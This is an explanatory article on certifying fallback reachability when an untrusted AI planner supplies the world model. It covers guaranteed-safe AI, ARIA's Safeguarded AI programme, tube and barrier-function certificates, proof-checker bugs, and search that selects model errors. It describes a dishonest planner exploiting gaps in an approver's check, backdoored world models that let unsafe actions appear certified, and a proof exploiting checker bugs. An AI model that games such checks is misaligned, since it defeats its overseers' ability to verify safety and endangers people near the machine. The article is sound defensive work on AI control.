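# Certifying that a safe fallback stays reachable when an untrusted AI planner supplies the world model

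## The planner, the approver and the fallback

Many autonomous machines have a fallback, a fixed procedure meant to bring the machine from wherever it is to a state where it can stay without doing harm. A driverless lorry, for instance, brakes to a halt. A plan can take the machine to a point where the fallback no longer works, so before the machine carries out a stretch of the plan, somebody has to check that the fallback will work all the way along it. That check relies on predictions, which are much harder to trust when one AI system both proposes the plan and supplies the model behind them, because the model may be wrong by accident or by design.

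### The braking example

A freight vehicle travels along a road at 20 m/s (72 km/h). An AI system, the *planner*, chooses its route, its speed and its distance from anything ahead. The *approver*, which can be a person, a program or a body such as a safety board, decides whether the vehicle may carry out the plan. The planner may well be honest, but the approver's check has to work even if it is not. Planner and approver are roles, and Eric Drexler pointed out in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that large, very capable models could fill any or all of the roles in a similar division of labour. An approver may therefore be as capable as the planner and still know nothing about the road except what the planner has supplied.

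The approver signs off one *plan segment* at a time, such as the next 500 m of the journey. Each segment ends at a checkpoint, and if no new approval arrives before the vehicle reaches it, the vehicle falls back. A *safe state* is one in which the system can remain indefinitely without harm. For the vehicle, that means standing still, clear of anything that might hit it, so stopping on a level crossing does not count.

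A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can be a few equations, code or a trained network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of such networks, from those that generate video of the future to those that track only a compact internal state no human can easily read. For the vehicle, a simple equation is enough. If it travels at speed *v* and its brakes slow it at a steady rate *a*, it stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The *supplied model*, the world model that comes from the planner or from the same source, puts *a* at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The plan always leaves 30 m clear ahead, so there appears to be a margin of 5 m.

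On one wet patch the true braking deceleration is 5 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m. A vehicle that starts braking there at that speed, 30 m from an obstacle, hits it at 10 m/s.

The approver wants to establish *fallback reachability*, meaning that from every state on the plan segment, the fallback reaches a safe state without passing through a failure. A vehicle that could stop at the start of the segment and at its end, but not on the wet patch in between, lacks this property. A *certificate* is evidence for fallback reachability that takes less work to check than to find. Here it might be a table that gives the vehicle's speed, the clear distance ahead and the predicted stopping distance for each position on the segment. The planner may have searched through thousands of routes to find one where the vehicle can always stop within the clear distance, but the approver only has to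 recompute the stopping distances and compare them with the clear distances.

Every row of that table passes under the supplied model, and the arithmetic is right, but the vehicle still crashes. The wet patch is a *model gap*, a region of states and actions in which the supplied model predicts something materially false. The error has to be material because every model is slightly wrong. Stopping within 30 m from 20 m/s takes a deceleration of about 6.7 m/s², so if the vehicle could actually brake at 7 m/s², the model would be wrong but its conclusion would still hold. A gap can also lie in the brake timing. At 20 m/s the vehicle covers the 5 m margin in a quarter of a second, so brakes that engage 0.3 seconds later than predicted would use it up even on a dry road. Wang and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle, the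 model predicts a clear path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors cause harm through the decisions that depend on them.

### Three reasons for a wrong model

The supplied model gives 8 m/s² on a patch where the true value is 5. The error could have arisen in three different ways. All three lead to the same collision, but what the approver may assume differs in each case.

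**Honest error.** The engineers measured the brakes on dry days and nobody thought about rain. Wang and colleagues list incomplete data, partial observation and model bias among the causes of error that don't require an attacker. An error of this sort is unrelated to the particular plan or to how the approver checks. The approver may therefore assume that braking records from similar roads in similar weather are a fair guide to the road ahead, and that the supplier will correct the figure once someone points out the error. It cannot assume that the error is small, or use records from dry days, however many it has, to judge braking on wet ones.

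A planner compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans that the model is too optimistic about. Suppose the vehicle can take a dry road or a slightly shorter wet one. To stop within 30 m on the wet road, it would have to slow to about 17 m/s, and the dry road would then be quicker. The supplied model treats both roads as dry, so the planner picks the wet one. This can happen without any deception. Because the search has selected a road where the model is wrong, the model's good average record across all roads no longer supports this plan.

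The approver may still assume that nobody arranged the error to defeat the check, so a fresh measurement on the chosen road would expose it as easily as an honest mistake. This assumption is weaker if the planner can resubmit rejected plans until one passes, because the search then selects for plans that exploit gaps in the check as well as errors in the model.

**Deliberate errors.** The planner, someone who trained it, or an intruder who tampered with the data may have planted the gap. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault, the backdoor. An attacker implants it through poisoned training examples. It survives training and validation on clean data, then corrupts the prediction when a trigger appears, such as an ordinary-looking object or sign. The system may then store the outcome as legitimate experience, which strengthens the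 fault. For example, a vehicle model with a backdoor could predict wet braking correctly except beside one kind of road sign. Liu and colleagues warn that when a world model serves as the safety check, a confident wrong prediction can make an unsafe action "appear certified".

When the supplier might have planted an error in the model, the approver may assume only what it has established without the supplier's help. A test that the supplier could foresee is weak evidence, since the supplier could have made the model behave well on exactly that test. But the supplier controls the model, not the friction of the road, so a braking test on the actual stretch, with the sign in place, would still give 5 m/s², provided that the supplier does not also control the instruments.

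The figure of 8 looks the same in all three cases, and the approver often will not know which one it faces. Treating every error as planted is cautious, but it means discarding evidence that would be good if the supplier were merely careless, and rejecting sound plans as well. It can also be hard to tell mistake from deceit within a single AI system. The approver cannot take a planner's account of its surroundings on trust, since *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and not in a simulation.

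### The guaranteed-safe design

The question grew out of a proposal for using powerful AI systems without having to trust them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. For the vehicle, the three parts are the braking equation with its figure for *a*, the rule that the vehicle must never hit anything, and the program that checks the table.

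Part of the appeal is that verification doesn't depend on how the planner works inside. The planner can be an opaque network, because only plans that pass verification go ahead. People must instead trust the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that somebody has to be able to do so. They grade the ways of obtaining a world model from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model in full, and level 4 requires a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law.

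They also suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The main challenge they foresee for this method is predictive accuracy. If the language model is also the planner, or comes from the same source, there is a second challenge, because the design then relies on a world model from a source it was meant not to trust.

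Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. One of the replies is that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is a fair answer, but it reassures the approver less, because a planner that has an accurate model might not share it.

They also reply that the guarantee can account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000, which is why short plan segments help. But ε has to hold for the steps that the plan actually takes. An average error rate from past driving can be used for ε if the errors are accidental and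 the driving is similar. If a search has favoured the wet road, or someone has deliberately put the model's gap there, the average no longer bounds the error rate on the plan's steps.

The approver can also require the fallback to work under a whole *model set* instead of a single figure, for example every braking rate from 4 to 8 m/s². Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want the world model to over-approximate the relevant effects conservatively where feasible. A model set is a *sound overapproximation* if it contains what really happens, as this one does on the wet patch. The vehicle has to drive more slowly as a result, because at 4 m/s² it can stop within 30 m only from about 15 m/s or less.

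Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI system if they appear. They add that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, so the design needs a trustworthy fallback that can take over and move the system to a safe state. In their autonomous vehicle example, the fallback has a smaller safety specification and world models that assume less about the surroundings. They also suggest approving the AI system only for a limited time, after which operations stop or move to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. The plan segment and its checkpoint work the same way.

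### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system began at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. The work's first programme director, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had sketched the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He later marked that draft as largely outdated by the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which centred on a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI systems would help to write a mathematical model of the task, search for proofs about it and train a controller that could pass the check. Teams of humans would audit the model, which was to be the "root of trust" for everything else. If verification of the main controller failed, a backup policy would take over. It would perform the task less well but have stronger guarantees across a wider range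 of situations.

ARIA has since stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity.

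Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change: the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools, and the lower likelihood of timely international agreement on a gatekeeper. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce software and other designs, with proofs that both are correct. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists a total budget of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects. The work is due to end in late 2027.

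An approver can accept an AI-written proof without trusting the AI, because a small, trusted program checks each step and rejects any false proof. For the freight vehicle, such a program can confirm that a braking rate of 8 m/s² brings the vehicle to rest within 30 m, but not that the vehicle can brake at that rate. Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, people will rely more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and will have to audit these carefully. The thesis still lists a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified as one system, as a possible application. It leaves open how much AI can help with this work, which depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

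## What a fallback certificate proves and what it assumes

A fallback certificate proves that if the model is right, the fallback works from every state on the plan segment. Its value on a real road depends on how far the vehicle can stray from the prediction before the proof stops applying.

### Defining fallback reachability

Let *z* be the state of the system. For the freight vehicle, *z* consists of its speed and the clear distance ahead. If the system takes action *u* in state *z*, the model predicts a next state *f*(*z*, *u*). The *failure set* contains every state that counts as harm, such as contact with an obstacle. The safety margin *l*(*z*) is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The vehicle's margin is the clear distance ahead, which becomes negative past the point of impact.

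A state with a large margin can still be hopeless, because a crash may already be unavoidable. The useful number is the worst margin still to come under the best possible driving:

*V*(*z*) = sup over policies of the smallest value that *l* takes from now on

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and "sup" is the highest value that policies can reach or approach. If *V*(*z*) is positive, some policy keeps the system out of failure for good. The function obeys a recursion:

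*V*(*z*) = min{ *l*(*z*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*z*, *u*)) }

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the next action, and the best policy chooses the action that makes the latter as large as possible. To compute *V*, a program starts by setting it equal to *l* everywhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After *k* rounds, the result is the best achievable worst margin over the next *k* steps. This value never rises from one round to the next, and it settles on *V* if the system has finitely many states and actions.

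The vehicle on the wet patch is travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m clear ahead, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². Under full braking, its margin at one-second intervals is 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10 m. Full braking is the best available action in a single lane, so the recursion gives the starting state a *V* of −10 m, although the margin there is still 30 m. Under the supplied model's 8 m/s², *V* for the same state is +5 m.

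*V* is still too permissive for an approver, because it allows any policy. A positive value means that an ideal driver could avoid the crash, but the vehicle has only the procedure its engineers installed. The approver therefore replaces the maximum over *u* with the fallback's own action, which can lower the value but never raise it. Avoiding failure is also a weaker property than reaching a safe state. For example, a vehicle can avoid a crash by circling a roundabout, but only until it runs out of fuel. So the definition also needs a *safe set*, which lies outside the failure set and which the system can always stay in by taking some holding action, such as leaving the brakes on.

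A state passes if the fallback, started there, enters the safe set within *H* steps and has a positive margin at every step on the way. The holding action then takes over, so a finite check covers all later steps too.

A segment passes only if every state on it passes, because the approver does not choose when the fallback starts. A sensor fault or a late approval can trigger it anywhere, and a dishonest planner might cause the fault at the worst spot. A 500 m segment therefore fails if the fallback works on only 490 m of it. The check must also cover the places the vehicle might be off its planned line, since no vehicle follows the line exactly. It must cover the places between the rows of the table too. If the rows are 10 m apart, the clear distance could dip and recover between two of them. The approver needs closer rows or a limit on how fast the margin can change.

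### One fallback for all the models

When the approver is unsure of the model and uses a set of models, a single fallback has to work under every model in the set. This is a stronger requirement than each model having some fallback that works, possibly a different one for each.

Suppose the vehicle is doing 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead. Two models agree on everything except which side lane is open.

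| Fallback | If the left lane is open | If the right lane is open |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | Clears the obstacle | Crashes |
| Swerve right | Crashes | Clears the obstacle |
| Brake on a dry road (8 m/s²) | Stops after 25 m | Stops after 25 m |
| Brake on the wet patch (5 m/s²) | Crashes | Crashes |

On a dry road, braking works in both models, so the uncertainty about the lanes doesn't matter. On the wet patch, each model has a swerve that works, but no single fallback works in both. An approver who checks the models separately and accepts a different fallback for each will wrongly approve the wet segment. A planner could submit a valid proof for each model. The approver avoids this mistake by choosing one fallback first and then checking it in both models.

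The vehicle can sometimes get a single fallback that works in both models by checking which lane is open and then swerving into it. If a swerve must begin at least 20 m before the obstacle, the vehicle has 10 m, or half a second, to find out which lane is open. The segment is therefore acceptable with a camera that needs 0.3 seconds, but not with one that needs 0.8 seconds. The camera's reading must also differ between the two cases, and until it arrives the vehicle must do nothing that rules out either swerve.

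The recursion can take this into account if it keeps track of the models still in play. With *M* for the current model set and *m* for one model in it,

*V*(*z*, *M*) = min{ *l*(*z*), max over *u* of min over *m* in *M* of *V*(*m*(*z*, *u*), *M*′) }

where *M*′ contains the models that would survive the vehicle's next observation if *m* were true. The approver can choose the initial *M* by how probable the data make each model, among other ways. An observation helps only if it shrinks *M* while the system can still act on the difference.

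Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach for people, whose behaviour they doubt anyone can model both accurately and readably. The world model can list possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier then has to check the safety specification against all of them. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and the fallback has to cope with both, so nobody has to predict which will happen.

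### From the model to the road

Suppose the model gives a set of possible next states for each action instead of a single prediction. The approver's program starts from the vehicle's current state, applies the fallback's action and collects every next state the model allows. It then repeats this from each of those states, for *H* steps in total. The resulting series of sets is often called a tube.

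If the true next state always lies in the predicted set, then the vehicle is inside the first set after one step, inside the second after two, and so on to the end. If no set in the tube touches the failure set, and the last one lies wholly in the safe set, the real vehicle stops safely. This induction is all that connects the proof to the real vehicle, and its one premise is that the model is a sound overapproximation. The premise only has to hold for the states and actions that the fallback passes through, which is a much weaker requirement than a correct model of traffic.

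The tube must allow the model to vary from one step to the next. A vehicle that rolls off dry asphalt onto the wet patch brakes at 8 m/s² and then at 5, so no single constant rate describes the stop. This variation is harmless for braking, because any mixture of rates between 4 and 8 m/s² stops the vehicle at least as soon as a steady 4. But a trailer that can withstand a steady wind from either side may still tip over if gusts alternate in time with its sway.

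Often the approver has a single-valued model and a bound on its error. Let *e* be the most by which the model can misplace the next state when it starts from the true one. Let *L* be the growth factor: if two states are some distance apart, the model puts their successors at most *L* times as far apart. Call the gap between the real and the predicted state after *k* steps *d*ₖ. During the next step the old gap grows to at most *L*·*d*ₖ and the model adds a fresh error of at most *e*, so

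*d*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *L*·*d*ₖ + *e*

The gap starts at zero. It is then at most *e*, then *e*(1 + *L*), then *e*(1 + *L* + *L*²). Summing the series over *H* steps gives a tube of radius

*e*(*L*^*H* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

or simply *eH* if *L* is 1. The fallback works in reality if the predicted path stays at least this far from failure and ends at least this far inside the safe set.

Braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, or 20 steps of 0.125 seconds. With *e* = 0.1 m and *L* = 1.1, 1.1²⁰ is about 6.73 and the radius is about 5.7 m. The braking table has a margin of 5 m, so it fails, even though the model is never off by more than 10 cm in any one step. Slowing to about 19.7 m/s would be enough to pass. The radius grows sharply with the horizon. At 40 steps it is 44 m, and a 5 m margin covers at most 18 steps. A fallback that corrects its own course can bring *L* below 1, which keeps the accumulated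 error bounded. At *L* = 0.9, the tube's radius never exceeds 1 m, however long the fallback runs.

Measuring *e* by position alone can miss the danger. On the wet patch, a model that assumes braking at 8 m/s² misplaces the vehicle by only about 2 cm in each eighth-of-a-second step, but it also gets the speed wrong by almost 0.4 m/s. These speed errors accumulate, and by the time the vehicle stops, they have added 15 m to the stopping distance. The bound must therefore cover the whole state, and it must hold throughout the tube because the real vehicle may be anywhere in it.

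### Making and checking certificates

The simplest kind of certificate is a simulation of the fallback. In *model predictive shielding*, just before the system takes an action proposed by an untrusted controller, a program predicts the resulting state and simulates a backup policy from there for *N* steps. If the simulation ends in a safe equilibrium, the predicted state is *recoverable* and the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes control. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety follows by induction because the system starts in a recoverable state, every accepted action leads to another recoverable state, and the backup policy keeps the system in the recoverable set.

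The vehicle's table applies the same test to a whole segment in advance. The induction assumes that the program uses the true transition function, which gives the next state for each action. If the program uses the supplied model instead, the shield will allow the vehicle to travel at 20 m/s on the wet patch every time.

Fallbacks also reduce performance. A backup policy that only halts can leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle it could have driven around. Banerjee and colleagues therefore search for a recovery that makes progress while passing only through recoverable states. Across 13 benchmarks, their shield intervened 76% less often than an ordinary shield.

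Simulating one path is not enough to certify a fallback if the system's state is uncertain. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone consider machines that rely on a neural network for perception. In one simulation, an aircraft follows a taxiway using position estimates from a network trained on clear mornings. When rain starts after 20 seconds, the estimates degrade at once and the aircraft runs off the taxiway in all 20 trials. A fallback therefore has to work without the network. A delivery drone's fallback might be to land, but landing blindly could put it on a road or in a tree.

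The controller computes two plans at every step, one for the task and one for the fallback. The fallback may use only the measurements that remain reliable when the network fails. Its tube, the set of states the system could pass through while following the plan, must account for every disturbance and every perception error up to a chosen size. The tube must also end in a recovery region, which for the drone means standing still on the ground. A single fallback must work in all these cases, which is a stronger requirement than having a separate fallback for each. The two plans must share their first action because the controller has to act before it knows whether the network is about to fail. If the network fails one step later, the rest of the fallback plan still applies. A larger allowance for perception errors makes the drone more cautious, while a smaller one sends it into the fallback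 more often. The guarantee also depends on a monitor that detects during execution when the errors exceed the allowance.

A *barrier function* makes the simulation unnecessary. It is a function *B* that is negative throughout the failure set and, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative while the fallback is running. A system that starts with *B* nonnegative therefore cannot fail. A checker has to examine only single steps, but it must do so for the whole region where *B* is nonnegative. For the vehicle, *B* can be the clear distance minus *v*²/(2*a*), which stays constant under full braking if *a* is the true braking rate. With *a* set to 8, *B* starts at 5 m. If the true rate is 5, *B* initially falls at 7.5 m per second and drops below zero in under a second.

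A barrier function shows only that the system avoids failure. To show that the system also reaches a safe state, the certificate needs a second quantity, such as a vehicle's speed, that keeps falling until the system gets there. Ammann expects that people will train neural networks to serve as such functions for complicated systems, since nobody could write them by hand.

### Untrusted provers and trusted checkers

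Finding a barrier function can be very hard, but the approver can leave the search to the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is easy. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that for software too, it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

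However, the approver must control which statement is proved. A planner that can also choose the theorem can prove an easier one, for instance that the vehicle stops within 30 m if its brakes can decelerate it at 8 m/s². The approver must supply the plan segment, the fallback, the failure set and the model set, or at least inspect and accept them.

Proofs of this kind used to be scarce. Formally verifying software took years of expert effort, too much for most projects, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote the proofs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. Mathematics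 has changed in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines. That is too long for a human to read, but the small kernel of the proof language Lean could check it.

Even small checkers have bugs, and a dishonest prover has a reason to look for them. Skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how, in July 2026, a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted because of an error in its own code. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the formal report. Checking each proof with a second, independently written kernel helps, since two programs seldom share a bug. But according to the release notes of Lean (2026), one proof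 can exploit different bugs in two checkers at once, and the programmer had demonstrated this. By September, adversarial testing with AI had found three more soundness problems, according to the notes for Lean (2026) version 4.34.0.

An approver of fallback certificates can use a simpler checker than Lean. A program that recomputes a tube needs only arithmetic and a few comparisons, so there are far fewer places where it could have an unnoticed bug than in a checker for all of mathematics. But the program must round every result in the unfavourable direction.

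Because the proof is easy to produce and the checker is small, the approver mostly has to trust the model. This is true even of Claude's software proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover inputs under 64 MB in a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment. A model of a wet road is harder to trust, because a road has no equivalent of the published specification that processor makers try to follow.

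### Do useful overapproximations exist?

A sound overapproximation is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful. For example, a model that allows any braking rate from zero upwards includes the true rate on every road, but no moving vehicle can be certified with it because it allows for brakes that don't work at all. The dispute is over whether anyone can build models of the physical world that are broad enough to include what actually happens and narrow enough to certify a worthwhile plan.

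In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation of the world over a short time. The essay's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not bring it down, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine has to describe the actual machine being used, and only physical inspection can establish that it does. For the freight vehicle, that would mean inspecting the brakes.

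Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough, and would rather spend the effort listing the threats and examining each one directly.

Ammann replied to both that a model can be sound without being exact. It may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without giving its value. In her boldest example, she proposes to assess a new virus by checking only whether any of its proteins could get it through the membrane of a human cell, which involves a patch with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. Dickson had supposed that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a human body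 of some 36 trillion cells for years. Because Ammann's test leaves a wide margin, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The reply shows how much work a well-chosen bound can save, but the bound covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson's essay mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools, which a test of membrane entry would miss. Ammann's other example, a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, is weaker. Its designers approximated the rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. As she acknowledges, nobody has certified how far that approximation can be wrong, so the model is useful but has not been shown to be sound.

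Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that useful sound overapproximations are feasible and asked for a working demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also called monitoring during execution an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed there was a guarantee. That objection goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model contains reality, and a monitor checks for signs that it does not. But anyone who says a monitor is needed concedes that nobody has proved this condition.

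The two sides disagree less about scope than their language suggests. Ammann limits the approach to fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. She also points out that if a backup controller can always take over, the verifier only has to show that the main controller keeps the system recoverable over a short horizon, perhaps a couple of steps. For the freight vehicle, the overapproximation then only has to cover a few seconds of braking.

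Someone still has to choose the lower end of the range. The set from 4 to 8 m/s² is not sound on ice, where the vehicle might brake at only 1 m/s². Extending the set down to 1 m/s² would cover ice, but with 30 m of clear road ahead it would reduce the permitted speed from about 15 m/s to about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) on every road where the approver could not rule ice out. A proof cannot settle which set is right, because that depends on what is on the road.

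## How plans come to rely on errors in the model

A planner that chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to choose one that turns out worse than the model predicts, as with the wet road. This tendency grows stronger as the planner compares more plans.

Suppose a thousand routes would each take the vehicle exactly an hour, and the model's estimates scatter around the true time in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute. The route with the lowest estimate will typically look more than three minutes faster than it is. With only ten routes, it would typically look about a minute and a half faster than it is. The model is right on average, but its estimate for the chosen route is almost always too low. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

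The risk from rare, large errors depends even more strongly on how many routes the search covers. If one route in a thousand has a wet patch that the model treats as dry, a search over ten routes has about a 1% chance of including such a route, and a search over 5,000 routes has a more than 99% chance.

When a certificate is required, the search still favours plans that rely on errors in the model, including errors about the fallback. If driving faster saves time, the planner will choose the highest speed the certificate allows. With 30 m of clear road and a predicted braking rate of 8 m/s², that speed is 21.9 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s could still stop in time if the true braking rate were as low as 6.7 m/s², but at 21.9 m/s it would crash even if the true rate were 7.9 m/s².

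### Longer search, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using world models that other researchers had trained and released. Each model turns a camera image into numerical features and predicts how they change over a block of five actions. A planner then searches for 25 actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the features of a goal image.

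Tian and colleagues' main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each of 30 iterations, it draws 300 action sequences at random from a distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and refits the distribution to them. The plan is the mean of the final distribution. Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds when it can replan along the way, which hides the quality of any single search. Tian and colleagues instead executed the current plan after every iteration, each time from the same starting point in a simulator. This showed when the search had found a working plan and whether later iterations kept it.

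In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, CEM's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 iterations the success rate was 0.28.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not. Among the problems a planner solves at some iteration, its *adversarial rate* is the share that its final plan fails to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where a comparison was possible, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced.

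They ran the same test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, averages its sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate without and with the round-trip check, the remedy they propose. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the average plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan.

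| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
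| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

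Seven combinations lost at least 14% of what they had solved, and these included both planners and all three models. The other six lost 8% or less. So a search with an ordinary budget often ends in a model error, but not always.

Another measurement supports the selection explanation. The team executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on model error.

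The error on Wall came from a mismatch in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, yet its error on held-out data looked normal. CEM kept the action sequences that scored well, and those used actions that were too large. This happened even though nobody had planted the error and nothing in CEM looks for errors. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

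Restricting every action to the range seen in training reduced the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. Nearly all the actions on Cube were already within that range, and the failing plans combined them into sequences that the model mispredicted.

An approver would struggle to recognise such plans from the model's own output, because the search has already shaped the predicted path to look successful. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, measuring how often each score ranked a plan that now failed as more suspicious than one that still worked. Guessing gives 0.5. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56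 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, and scores based on the size of the planned actions got no higher than 0.63.

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 tasks and found that its false predictions cluster where training data is thin. Three warning signals that need no labelled examples tracked the size of the error across 9,000 held-out sequences. One signal measures how much a predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again.

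But Hansen and Wang's signals were tested on ordinary recorded sequences, and no planner had searched for sequences on which the model would go wrong. Thin data doesn't explain the failures on Wall either. The fault there was in the labels, and all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is. Hansen and Wang's signals may work better on optimised plans than the scores that Tian and colleagues tried, but success on recorded sequences isn't evidence of that.

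### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy checks predicted states against the actions that are supposed to produce them, which a plan includes but a predicted image does not. They train a small network on the world model's own training data to infer the actions between two consecutive states. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds any mismatch with the planned actions to the predicted cost. If a plan for the freight vehicle called for light braking but the predicted speeds fell as if under full braking, the mismatch would raise the plan's predicted cost.

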